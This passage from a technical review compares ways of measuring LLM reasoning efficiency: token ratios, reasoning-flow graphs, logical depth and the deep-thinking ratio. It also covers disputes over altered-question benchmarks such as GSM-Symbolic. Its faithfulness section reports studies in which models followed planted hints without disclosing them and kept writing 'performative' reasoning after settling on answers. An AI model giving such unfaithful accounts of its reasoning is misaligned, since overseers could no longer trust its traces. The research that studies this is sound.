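| Medium | 86% | 4,692 | 0.18 | 82.2 | 3.3 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 0.09 | 81.6 | 1.6 |
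| Extra high | 90% | 13,271 | 0.07 | 81.6 | 1.3 |

E0 is highest with no reasoning, OckScore with medium reasoning, and TES with low reasoning. The E0 result is the most worrying, because GPT-5.5 gets about three-quarters of the problems wrong without reasoning, but its wrong answers are so short that they hardly affect the token total. Similarly, on CogniLoad, GLM-Z1-32B has a higher E0 than GPT-5-mini even though it gets 48% of the problems right and GPT-5-mini gets 79%. Kaiser and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report accuracy, length and completion rate alongside E0, which is not enough on its own for choosing a model.

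The measures can also give conflicting results for a single step. Moving from medium to extra high gains four points but uses 2.8 times the tokens. Wani and colleagues' formula gives 1.4 for this step, meaning the gain more than justifies the extra reasoning, but the OckScore falls slightly. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how much the user values four more right answers in a hundred, which token counts don't measure.

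TES is most useful for comparing tasks. For GPT-5.2 at its medium setting, Wani and colleagues report 8.0 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 1.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that depends largely on knowledge. The gap makes sense because a model that doesn't know a fact usually won't find it by thinking longer. At the highest setting, the scores fell to 3.8 and 0.3. More reasoning lowered accuracy in two cases, but either drop could be chance, since one was half a point and the other was 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond, or about three of its 198 questions.

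The formula gives misleading scores when reasoning makes a model worse. A loss of two points scores −1 if the model produced twice as many tokens and −0.2 if it produced ten times as many, so the more wasteful model gets the better score. The formula also needs a sensible baseline. One Grok model produced 870,000 tokens on a benchmark with reasoning off and 48,000 with it on, and Wani and colleagues had to leave the pair out. Google's Gemini models had no version without reasoning, so the researchers compared them with the best non-reasoning model from any company, which mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models.

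### Tokens as a unit of cost

Companies use different tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), and this could distort comparisons between their models. Du and colleagues ran several companies' tokenizers over the same answers, and the totals differed by at most 10%. That is far too little to explain a 26-fold gap, but it could matter for models as close as GPT-5 and o3. The difference can also be larger, since Anthropic says that its tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 produces up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input as the previous one. This strengthens Du and colleagues' finding that Opus 4.7 writes about a quarter as much as Opus 4.6 on OckBench, because the new tokenizer would, if anything, inflate the newer model's count.

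A more serious problem is that token counts can misrank models by energy use. For one model on one machine, tokens are a good guide to energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that energy per token differed by less than 0.4% with reasoning on and off, so reasoning used more energy because it produced more text. But in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured 86 models with public weights and found that token counts put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two of Google's Gemma models wrote nearly the same number of tokens on the same hardware, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

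Energy per token also changes with the length of the answer. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer answer spreads the fixed energy use of a request over more tokens, so energy per token can fall while total energy rises. Yang and Armour found the opposite effect on busy machines, where the late tokens of long answers used two to five times as much energy as earlier ones.

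Yang and Armour avoid dividing accuracy by energy, because an inaccurate model that uses little energy can rank highest, as it can with E0. They instead select each model for which no other model scores at least as well with less energy. When they repeated this with tokens in place of energy, only 10 of the 25 models selected on energy were selected again. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) counts arithmetic operations per correct answer, which accounts for model size but requires information that companies seldom publish.

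Ranking models by time or money gives a different order from ranking them by tokens. Kaiser and colleagues found that a ranking by correct answers per second correlated with the E0 ranking at 0.90 on ProofWriter but only 0.27 on GSM8K. Running about 1,400 CogniLoad puzzles cost them $56 with GPT-5 and $57 with o3, so GPT-5 was slightly cheaper per correct answer, although o3 was more token-efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $307 and o4-mini $23, a much wider gap than the one between their token counts. On OckBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about half as much as GPT-5.4 despite writing 26 times as many tokens.

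A token count also can't show whether the reasoning is well organised. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between token count and reasoning-flow efficiency, a score for how strongly a trace's logical flow is concentrated on a few claims.

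## Efficiency judged from the reasoning itself

GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, solved a competition geometry problem correctly in 3,725 tokens. On another attempt at the same problem, it wrote 27,724 tokens, ran into an equation it couldn't solve and guessed wrong. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports both attempts, along with results from 25 answers per question collected from eight model variants on four benchmarks. In 29 of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, longer answers tended to be less accurate.

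This seems to conflict with OckBench, where GPT-5.5 got more problems right at settings that made it write more. But a higher setting gives a model room to finish hard problems, while at a fixed setting an answer probably gets long because the problem is hard or the attempt has gone wrong. Neither a token count nor a ratio like E0 is enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers have therefore tried to examine the reasoning itself, measuring how the claims in a trace depend on one another, how far its deductions get, and how the network's layers arrive at each token.

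### Drawing the claims as a graph

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses grid puzzles because software can check a model's intermediate claims as well as its solution. Its trace analysis focuses on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees so that no two tents touch and each row and column has the required number of tents.

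They first split the trace into sentences and extract the claims in each one, using fixed text patterns and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then looks for a rule by which each claim follows from earlier ones. If it finds one, the software draws an arrow from each premise to the conclusion. The puzzle software marks claims as right or wrong, except those about a half-filled grid, which are hard to check.

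To calculate reasoning-flow efficiency, η, imagine pouring one unit of water into the graph. The claims with no premises share it equally. Each claim passes on whatever it receives, in equal parts, to the claims that follow from it. If p(v) is claim v's share of all the flow added up over the graph, N is the number of claims and S is the number needed to state the solution, then

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

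η = (log N − H) ÷ (log N − log S)

H is the entropy of the flow, which is high when the flow is spread evenly and low when a few claims receive most of it. Suppose a trace has eight claims and the solution needs two. With logarithms to base 2, log 8 is 3 and log 2 is 1, so η is (3 − H) ÷ 2.

| How the eight claims are connected | Shares of the flow | H | η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No connections | 1/8 each | 3 | 0 |
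| A single chain, each claim leading to the next | 1/8 each | 3 | 0 |
| Six clues lead to claim 7, which leads to claim 8 | 1/18 for each clue, 1/3 each for claims 7 and 8 | 2.45 | 0.28 |
| All the flow on the two solution claims | 1/2 each | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is a limit that no real graph of eight claims can reach, because every claim receives some flow.

Berdoz and colleagues describe low entropy as reasoning concentrated on a single path. A chain is a single path, but its η is 0 because the whole unit of water passes through every claim, which makes the shares equal. A direct proof with no wasted steps would therefore get the same score as eight unrelated statements. η is higher when many claims converge on a few. That may suit Tents, where a solver combines many clues, but it would be a poor way to grade a step-by-step calculation.

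### What η tracks

The full benchmark has 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind per level. Each cell in the table gives the share of puzzles solved and the mean number of tokens.

| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 83.8%, 4,154 | 69.5%, 10,180 | 58.1%, 17,274 | 5.7%, 19,862 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1%, 7,695 | 53.3%, 20,633 | 44.8%, 27,038 | 0%, 36,787 |
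| Kimi K2 | 77.1%, 10,601 | 56.2%, 29,714 | 41.0%, 43,751 | 1.0%, 61,307 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5%, 10,257 | 44.8%, 19,033 | 21.0%, 23,104 | 0%, 23,609 |

All four models wrote more as the puzzles got harder and solved fewer of them. Apple's researchers had reported a similar collapse in accuracy on other puzzles in 2025, but the models they tested wrote less as they got close to failure. Kimi K2 wrote about three times as much as GPT-5 on the hard puzzles and solved fewer. Some of the failures may have little to do with reasoning. GPT-5 solved all five normal Sudokus but none of the five easy ones, on which it wrote only about 800 tokens each, which looks more like a fault in the items or the answer format. The DeepSeek figures are also uncertain, since the paper reports 51.4% for normal puzzles in its text and 44.8% in its table.

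OpenAI hides GPT-5's trace, so Berdoz and colleagues could calculate η only for the other three models, on 85 solved Tents puzzles. Across these models, the correlation between η and token count was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.13, but the models behaved differently. The correlation was about −0.40 for both DeepSeek and Qwen3 and 0.18 for Kimi, and only Qwen3's was statistically significant. Longer traces may well have been less focused for DeepSeek and Qwen3.

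η rises with accuracy, at a correlation of 0.33, but "accuracy" here means the share of correct claims within a trace, because every one of the 85 traces ended in the right solution. To see whether η also relates to final answers, Berdoz and colleagues compared ten failed Tents traces with 35 successful ones on puzzles of similar size. The mean η was 0.055 for the failures and 0.127 for the successes. The failed traces also made more claims (256 against 168) and went wrong earlier. This is encouraging, but ten failures are very few.

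Token count predicted false claims better than η did. In one comparison, its correlation with claim accuracy was −0.58, while η's was 0.37. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since harder puzzles lead to both longer traces and more errors. But among puzzles of the same size, the correlation with token count still ranged from −0.32 to −0.77. Puzzles of the same size can differ in difficulty, so their explanation may be right, but length is still useful for deciding which traces to distrust.

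η is more useful for showing where the text went. Longer traces had more claims devoted to checking, relative to the claims that led to the solution (a correlation of 0.53). Restating a claim, which one might expect to be wasteful, went with slightly higher η. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that a recap of the key constraints can help a model keep to the point.

### How far the deductions get

A trace can be tidy without getting very far. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ReEfBench*, measure how many layers of deduction a model gets through. Their problems use invented words, so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. With ordinary words, a problem might state that Rex is a dog, that all dogs are vertebrates and that all vertebrates are animals. These premises have depth 0. "Rex is a vertebrate" has depth 1, because it takes one inference, and "Rex is an animal" has depth 2. In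 general, by the shortest derivation,

depth of a statement = 1 + the greatest depth among the statements it follows from

The researchers generate problems backwards, starting from a conclusion and adding premises until it reaches the desired depth, from 3 to 11. They also add irrelevant premises. The number of premises grows exponentially with depth, so the deepest problems are very demanding.

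A small language model labels each sentence of the answer and extracts the statements it makes. Ordinary software then checks whether each statement follows from the premises and works out its depth. The answer's logical depth is the depth of its deepest correct statement. The table shows averages over 100 problems at level 11 for eight of the 25 models. We calculated the last column from the others.

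| Model | Depth (of 11) | Correct | Mean tokens | Depth per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B-thinking | 10.5 | 51% | 16,800 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 10.3 | 63% | 3,500 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 10.0 | 30% | 3,400 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.0 | 17% | 3,700 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking off | 7.8 | 32% | 1,400 | 5.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 7.1 | 1% | 5,700 | 1.2 |
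| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.8 | 3% | 6,000 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2.9 | 5% | 700 | 4.1 |

The top two models reach about the same depth, but Claude uses roughly a fifth as many tokens as the other. The small distilled DeepSeek model, which learned from a larger model's traces, writes more than Claude and gets less than half as deep. Fu and colleagues call this type of model a "Hollow Mimic". They found something similar in the smaller Qwen3 models. These models reflect more often than their 32-billion-parameter teacher on easier problems, but their reflections less often lead to a new or deeper statement.

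Dividing depth by tokens brings back the weakness of E0: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores well because it writes little, even though it gets 95% of the problems wrong. Models can also reach considerable depth without solving the problem. DeepSeek-R1 gets through nine of the eleven layers on average but reaches the right answer only 17% of the time. QwQ-32B gets nearly as deep as Claude with thinking turned off, but solves only 1% of the problems, compared with Claude's 32%.

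The scoring software assigns depth to a statement regardless of the steps the model wrote before it, so a model that simply asserted the true conclusion of a level-11 problem would apparently get a depth of 11. The weaker models' low scores suggest that this doesn't happen often, but checking that the intermediate steps are present would remove the doubt.

Fu and colleagues conclude that deep reasoning doesn't require long traces. They report, as a level-11 result, that thinking adds only 8.8% to Claude's depth, but this figure matches their average over all levels. The greatest possible average is 7, and Claude is close to it in both modes, which leaves little room for a difference. At level 11, thinking increases depth by 31% and raises accuracy from 32% to 63%, as the table above shows. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long trace, supports their conclusion better because it reaches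 a depth of 10.0 with a fifth of the tokens its thinking counterpart uses. However, it gets only 30% of the problems right, compared with 51% for the thinking version.

### The layer at which a prediction settles

Chen and colleagues measure effort inside the network instead of in the text. A language model predicts the next token from its last layer's output, but researchers can apply the step that converts this output into a prediction to any earlier layer, and see which token the network would predict if it stopped there. For a word like "and", the prediction usually stops changing in the early layers. For a number after an equals sign, it may keep changing until close to the last layer.

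The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens that settle late:

deep-thinking ratio = tokens settling in the last part of the network ÷ all generated tokens

A token settles at the first layer whose prediction has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.5 from the final layer's prediction. This divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical. A token settles late if it settles at least 85% of the way through the network, which is layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B.

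The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The problems came from three sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA Diamond. For each model variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for length and 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence.

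The ratio therefore did better than length, but by less than the opposite signs suggest. If shorter answers are scored higher, the correlation with accuracy is 0.594. In 12 of the 32 combinations, shortness predicted accuracy better than the deep-thinking ratio did. The ratio's lead also comes from a single variant, GPT-OSS-120B at its low setting, whose longer answers were mostly the better ones. Without that variant, the average correlations are 0.68 for the ratio and 0.75 for shortness. Chen and colleagues object that preferring short answers is a rule found after the fact and gives no information about effort. That is a fair objection to shortness as an explanation, but it doesn't make the ratio a better predictor of accuracy.

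Correlations over five group averages are also usually stronger than correlations across individual answers. Easy questions could produce much of the pattern if they tend to get short, correct answers with a high ratio.

A more practical test compares answers to the same question. The researchers generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratio and took a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, this got 94.7% of AIME 2025 right, compared with 92.7% for a vote over all 48. It used half the tokens because the method stops the rejected answers early. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of two percentage points is less than one problem. The results table doesn't include a vote over a random half of the answers, which would save about as many tokens and might do nearly as well.

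The method calculates the ratio from only the first 50 tokens, and this worked as well as using the whole answer. This is also odd, because a model has hardly begun to reason by then. Either the first 50 tokens already carry some information about how the attempt will go, or much of the benefit comes from the voting.

The ratio doesn't measure the total amount of "deep thinking" in an answer. In the geometry example, it was 19.0% for the correct answer and 13.9% for the wrong one. But the wrong answer had about 3,850 late-settling tokens (13.9% of 27,724), over five times as many as the correct answer's 710 or so. It scored lower because it exceeded the correct answer in other tokens by an even larger factor.

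The result also depends on the choice of distance. When Chen and colleagues used another common way of comparing probabilities, the correlation on AIME 2025 changed from 0.87 to −0.70. When they raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning setting, accuracy went up but the ratio went down. They suggest that the model was spreading its computation over more tokens, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models, or even between settings of the same model, which would mean it lacks measurement invariance.

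Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, object that the ratio flags too many tokens to be informative alone. They tested three distilled DeepSeek models and combined the ratio with a measure of which tokens carry the most information about the correct answer. Between 63% and 94% of those informative tokens settled late, but they made up at most 10% of all late-settling tokens. Without the overall share of late-settling tokens, we can't tell whether 63% to 94% is more than chance. Yauw and colleagues also count a token as settled only once it stays close to the final prediction, whereas Chen and colleagues count it as settled the first time it gets close. The stricter rule flags more tokens, so it may account for some of the excess.

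### Graphs that a language model has drawn

η and logical depth both depend on a language model to read the trace. Fu and colleagues have the easier job, since nearly all their statements have the form "x is A". On 1,000 samples that people had labelled, their parser scored 94.3% on a standard measure that combines missed and false detections.

Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 of the inferences behind their arrows and found 75.5% fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. To test how much such errors matter, they removed or added a few arrows at random, which changed η by less than 10% on the largest puzzles. But their graphs have well over a hundred claims on average, so errors in a quarter of the inferences would affect many more arrows than they changed in the test.

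They also repeated the extraction with six different language models and report that η varied by only 1.9%. That is hard to reconcile with their results for the Qwen3 traces, where the average η was 0.15 with one extractor and 0.29 with another. The highest value came from using Qwen3 as the extractor for its own family's traces, although they found no general bias of extractors toward their own family. The ranking was more consistent, since all six extractors gave DeepSeek's traces the lowest η. These results support using η to compare traces processed by the same extractor, but not reporting a value as a property of the model alone.

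Results from puzzles may also not generalize, because puzzles have clear rules and a single solution, unlike most of what people ask models to do. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) draws graphs for a wider range of tasks, including competition mathematics and argument analysis. Average graph size ranged from about 29 to 456 nodes, but each node consistently had only one or two incoming connections, and different reasoning models produced similar structures. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that such graphs predict correctness better than length does. The approach therefore seems to work outside puzzles, but the automatic checking of claims doesn't carry over. Berdoz and colleagues expect that algebra software and program tests could check claims in mathematics and code, but there is no equivalent for an argument about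 history.

### Whether the trace reports the computation

Even a perfect graph describes only what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. A common test is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion that the answer is C. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed such hints without mentioning them in their traces. It also describes work from 2026 on "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

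If a trace is performative, η and logical depth describe how the model presented an answer it already had, not how efficiently it reasoned. They might still be useful to someone who has to read the trace or pay for it.

However, the same review cites two 2025 studies which found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study used only one type of hint on one benchmark. Faithfulness apparently depends on the model, the task and the reasoning itself. This gives some reason to trust η and logical depth more on hard puzzles, where models do much worse without a trace, than on easy ones they could answer at once.

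Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning trace by changing the trace. If the answer stays the same, the model may have answered directly from the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes such direct answers from those where the prompt affects the answer through the trace. Neither η nor logical depth includes such a check, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss any steps a model doesn't write down.

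Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) try to measure faithfulness and efficiency together in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They draw a graph of which steps support which, then examine what the model's predictions depend on. Suppose step 5 follows logically from steps 2 and 3. If the model can predict step 5 just as well from those two steps as from the whole trace so far, they account for what the prediction depends on. If the whole trace helps much more, the model is relying on something that the logic of the text doesn't show.

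They add up this dependence over the trace and divide it in two ways. As an invented example, say that a trace contains ten units of dependence:

| | Steps leading to the answer | Detours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained by visible support | 5 | 3 |
| Not explained by visible support | 1 | 1 |

The unfaithful share is 2 in 10 and the inefficient share is 4 in 10. A model's stated reasoning can therefore be faithful but include a detour, or be direct but omit the real reasons for the answer. On mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts, Liu and colleagues found that both shares were only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. Their measure of efficiency is not η, but the result is a reason for caution in assuming that η will track correctness beyond Tents.

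The deep-thinking ratio avoids the problem of faithfulness because it doesn't depend on what the text means. But it assumes that late settling reflects reasoning, and a token might also settle late because the model is choosing between two equally good phrasings. Some work connects the text with the layers. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) finds systematic differences between faithful and unfaithful traces in how content moves through the layers. In *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026), probes partly recovered the order and depth of reasoning steps from the middle layers of Qwen3-14B. As with other probes, this shows that the information is present but doesn't establish that the model uses it.

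Calculating the deep-thinking ratio requires access to a model's layers, so outsiders can't calculate it for GPT-5 or Claude. η requires the full trace, which also excludes GPT-5. Logical depth needs only whatever text a model returns, so Fu and colleagues could include Claude.

### Three scores for one answer

The three measures can easily give conflicting results for the same answer. If a model solves a level-11 problem in one unbroken chain of deductions, its logical depth is 11, the maximum, but η is 0 because the flow is equal at every step. If the model then checks its work, its logical depth stays at 11, but the deep-thinking ratio may fall because an answer token can settle in earlier layers after it has appeared once, as Chen and colleagues observed.

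Changing the reasoning setting could also move the scores in opposite directions. Turning on thinking made Claude's deductions deeper, whereas a higher setting lowered GPT-OSS-120B's deep-thinking ratio. The first measure would show better reasoning while the second would show less effort per token, and both results could be accurate.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of all three measures on the same models and problems. Yauw and colleagues compared the deep-thinking ratio only with another measure of individual tokens. The three original studies all used Qwen and DeepSeek models, but the versions and tasks differed. Such a comparison looks feasible, because a model with public weights could answer the ReEfBench problems while researchers record its layers, and the same traces could supply the logical depth and the graph for η.

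## When a system fails an altered question: is the fault in the system or the test?

Researchers can test whether a model is relying on a question it saw in training by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as people's names, and asking the question again. If the model then does worse, some researchers conclude that it was matching a remembered pattern instead of reasoning. Others question whether the change was harmless, since a system that reasons well could also do worse if the change made the question harder or more ambiguous.

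In one altered question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 190, because the small ones still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and got 185. But a pupil might also think that a teacher who mentions five small kiwis wants that detail used.

### Competence and performance

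Linguists distinguish competence, a person's underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows how to multiply can get a long multiplication wrong because she is tired or misread a digit, and someone who doesn't know how can get it right by having memorised the answer. The claim that a model can't reason is about competence, but a test only records performance.

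The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because almost any failure can be blamed on performance. To defend a system this way convincingly, we have to identify the factor that interfered, remove it, and check whether the failure goes away.

A fair alteration should make the question less familiar and change nothing else that affects its difficulty. The altered question should have only one reasonable reading, need the same number of steps, and use numbers of about the same size. It must still have an answer, which should be no longer than the original answer. If an alteration changes both familiarity and difficulty, we can't tell which one caused a drop in accuracy.

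### New names and numbers for old questions

The kiwi question comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 questions from the primary-school benchmark GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models.

They also wrote harder versions. In one original question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, so the answer becomes $24. The hardest also takes 25% off bills above $10, so the answer becomes $18. In a separate set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause meant to be irrelevant, like the one about small kiwis. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

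| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | "Irrelevant" clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

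Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models don't reason logically but try to reproduce steps from their training data. The drop in accuracy when conditions are added is weak evidence for this, because extra conditions make the questions harder for anyone. They reply that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps rises, but o1-preview's accuracy hardly fell, and without results from people we don't know how fast accuracy would fall for someone who reasons.

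Changing the names and numbers in a question is a fairer alteration, but it lowers the better models' scores only slightly. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that several of the reported effects weren't statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, but a score of 87% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so some of a drop to 79% could be luck.

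Some of the published scores also look like copying mistakes. The basic and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-7B got 50% and 33% of the original questions right, but both are listed at 25.6% on the altered ones, with the same standard deviation. The basic version's fall from 50% to 25.6% may therefore compare scores from two different models.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models with public weights again. They used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others:

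log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + ease of the template + effect of the alteration

The effect of the alteration was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The other 12 may also have had a small drop in performance that 100 original questions were too few to detect.

Długosz and colleagues found that the new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, so familiarity was not the only thing that had changed. They gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question containing 44 and 58 has a load of 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 has a load of 5.4. Once they allowed for this load, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

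Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this possibility and rejected it, because Gemma2-9B's arithmetic was nearly perfect on numbers as large as those in the answers. Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers didn't clearly affect that model but did affect several weaker ones.

The researchers then changed the solved examples in the prompt to see which kind of help made the drop disappear. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it disappeared when the model wrote a program and left the arithmetic to a computer. For Gemma-2B, it disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learnt in training. Długosz and colleagues accept that these diagnoses are guesses from the models' answers,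 but the differences between them show why a single verdict on "language models" is risky.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that their main point was the inconsistency across versions of the same question, not the average. They argue that someone who understands a question should get every renamed version right, and someone who doesn't should get them all wrong. Gemma2-9B got some versions right and others wrong, even when only the names changed. This is a better argument than the drop in the average, and it resembles the case for treating contradictions as evidence against understanding.

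But it depends on how consistent people are. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people's scores on such simple questions would hardly vary, but they didn't test any pupils. The variation they found is also less dramatic than it sounds. They report a gap of more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on sets of 100 questions. If the model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give its scores a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than the actual 3.0.

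### Clauses that may or may not matter

GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when the questions contained an extra clause, and luck or larger numbers can't explain the drop. The dispute is over whether the clauses were irrelevant, and some of the published examples support each side.

In one altered question, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview reduced the bill by 10%, to $261.90 instead of $291. It's hard to see a reading that would make this right. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation isn't meant to affect the answer, but the word "if" suggests that it should. Both o1 models left out the donated items, and many people might do the same.

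Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, thinking these would make it clear that the clause was irrelevant. The examples made little difference to the models they had focused on, though some weaker models improved a lot. But none of the examples contained an irrelevant clause, so they couldn't show the models what to do with one.

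A second, better-designed attempt gave the models eight other questions as examples. These did contain irrelevant clauses, and their solutions ignored them. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This is the paper's best evidence that the models were at fault, because the examples showed them what the questioner wanted. However, it covers only two small models from 2024.

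*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released the questions with added clauses, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. The drop on these questions was almost the same as in 2024.

They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and kept only the 117 questions (12%) with truly irrelevant clauses. On those questions, accuracy was at most two points lower with the clause than without it, and no model's drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

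The researchers conclude that the 2024 findings were valid for the models of that time but no longer describe the leading ones. However, they also found no drop in the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, so the different result must come from the choice of questions rather than progress since 2024.

With 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about two percentage points. A drop of a few points could therefore go undetected on the audited set, but a 30-point drop could not.

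The audit is the weak part. Opus 4.6 also labelled the clauses and would have kept 36% of them. The two auditors' agreement was only 0.32 on κ (kappa), a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If κ refers to the choice to keep or discard a question, they agreed on about 73% of the questions, compared with 61% by chance. On that assumption, Opus would also have kept roughly 100 of the 117, so GPT-5.5 was mostly just stricter. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the questions Opus kept.

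Even if the auditors agreed more, there would be a deeper problem, because both are language models and may share the tested models' errors. Suppose language models generally subtract the small kiwis when they shouldn't. A model acting as auditor would then label the clause about small kiwis ambiguous and discard the questions that expose the error. The tested models would do well on the remaining questions because the auditor makes the same mistake they do.

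The models' mistakes closely follow the auditor's labels. The researchers take this as a sign that the models respond sensibly to ambiguity, but a shared misreading would produce the same pattern.

Some of the labels look doubtful. The audit correctly removed a clause saying that three of a basketball player's shots were later confirmed as two-pointers, since that clearly could change his total. But it also removed "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would probably ignore if the question is about today's price. Yet it kept a clause about Luis taking unpaid days off in February in a question about a later month.

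The rerun therefore shows that GPT-4o's large drop depends on which clauses are in the test, but not that a careful person would have found the discarded clauses confusing.

### Puzzles that get bigger

Another way to alter a question is to keep its rules and make it larger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, did this with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

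The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so three disks take seven moves and ten take 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and software checked each one. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. The models had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

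On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When given a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same size.

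In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that these results come from the design of the test. He says Claude Opus wrote most of this reply. His objections affect different findings, and some affect very little.

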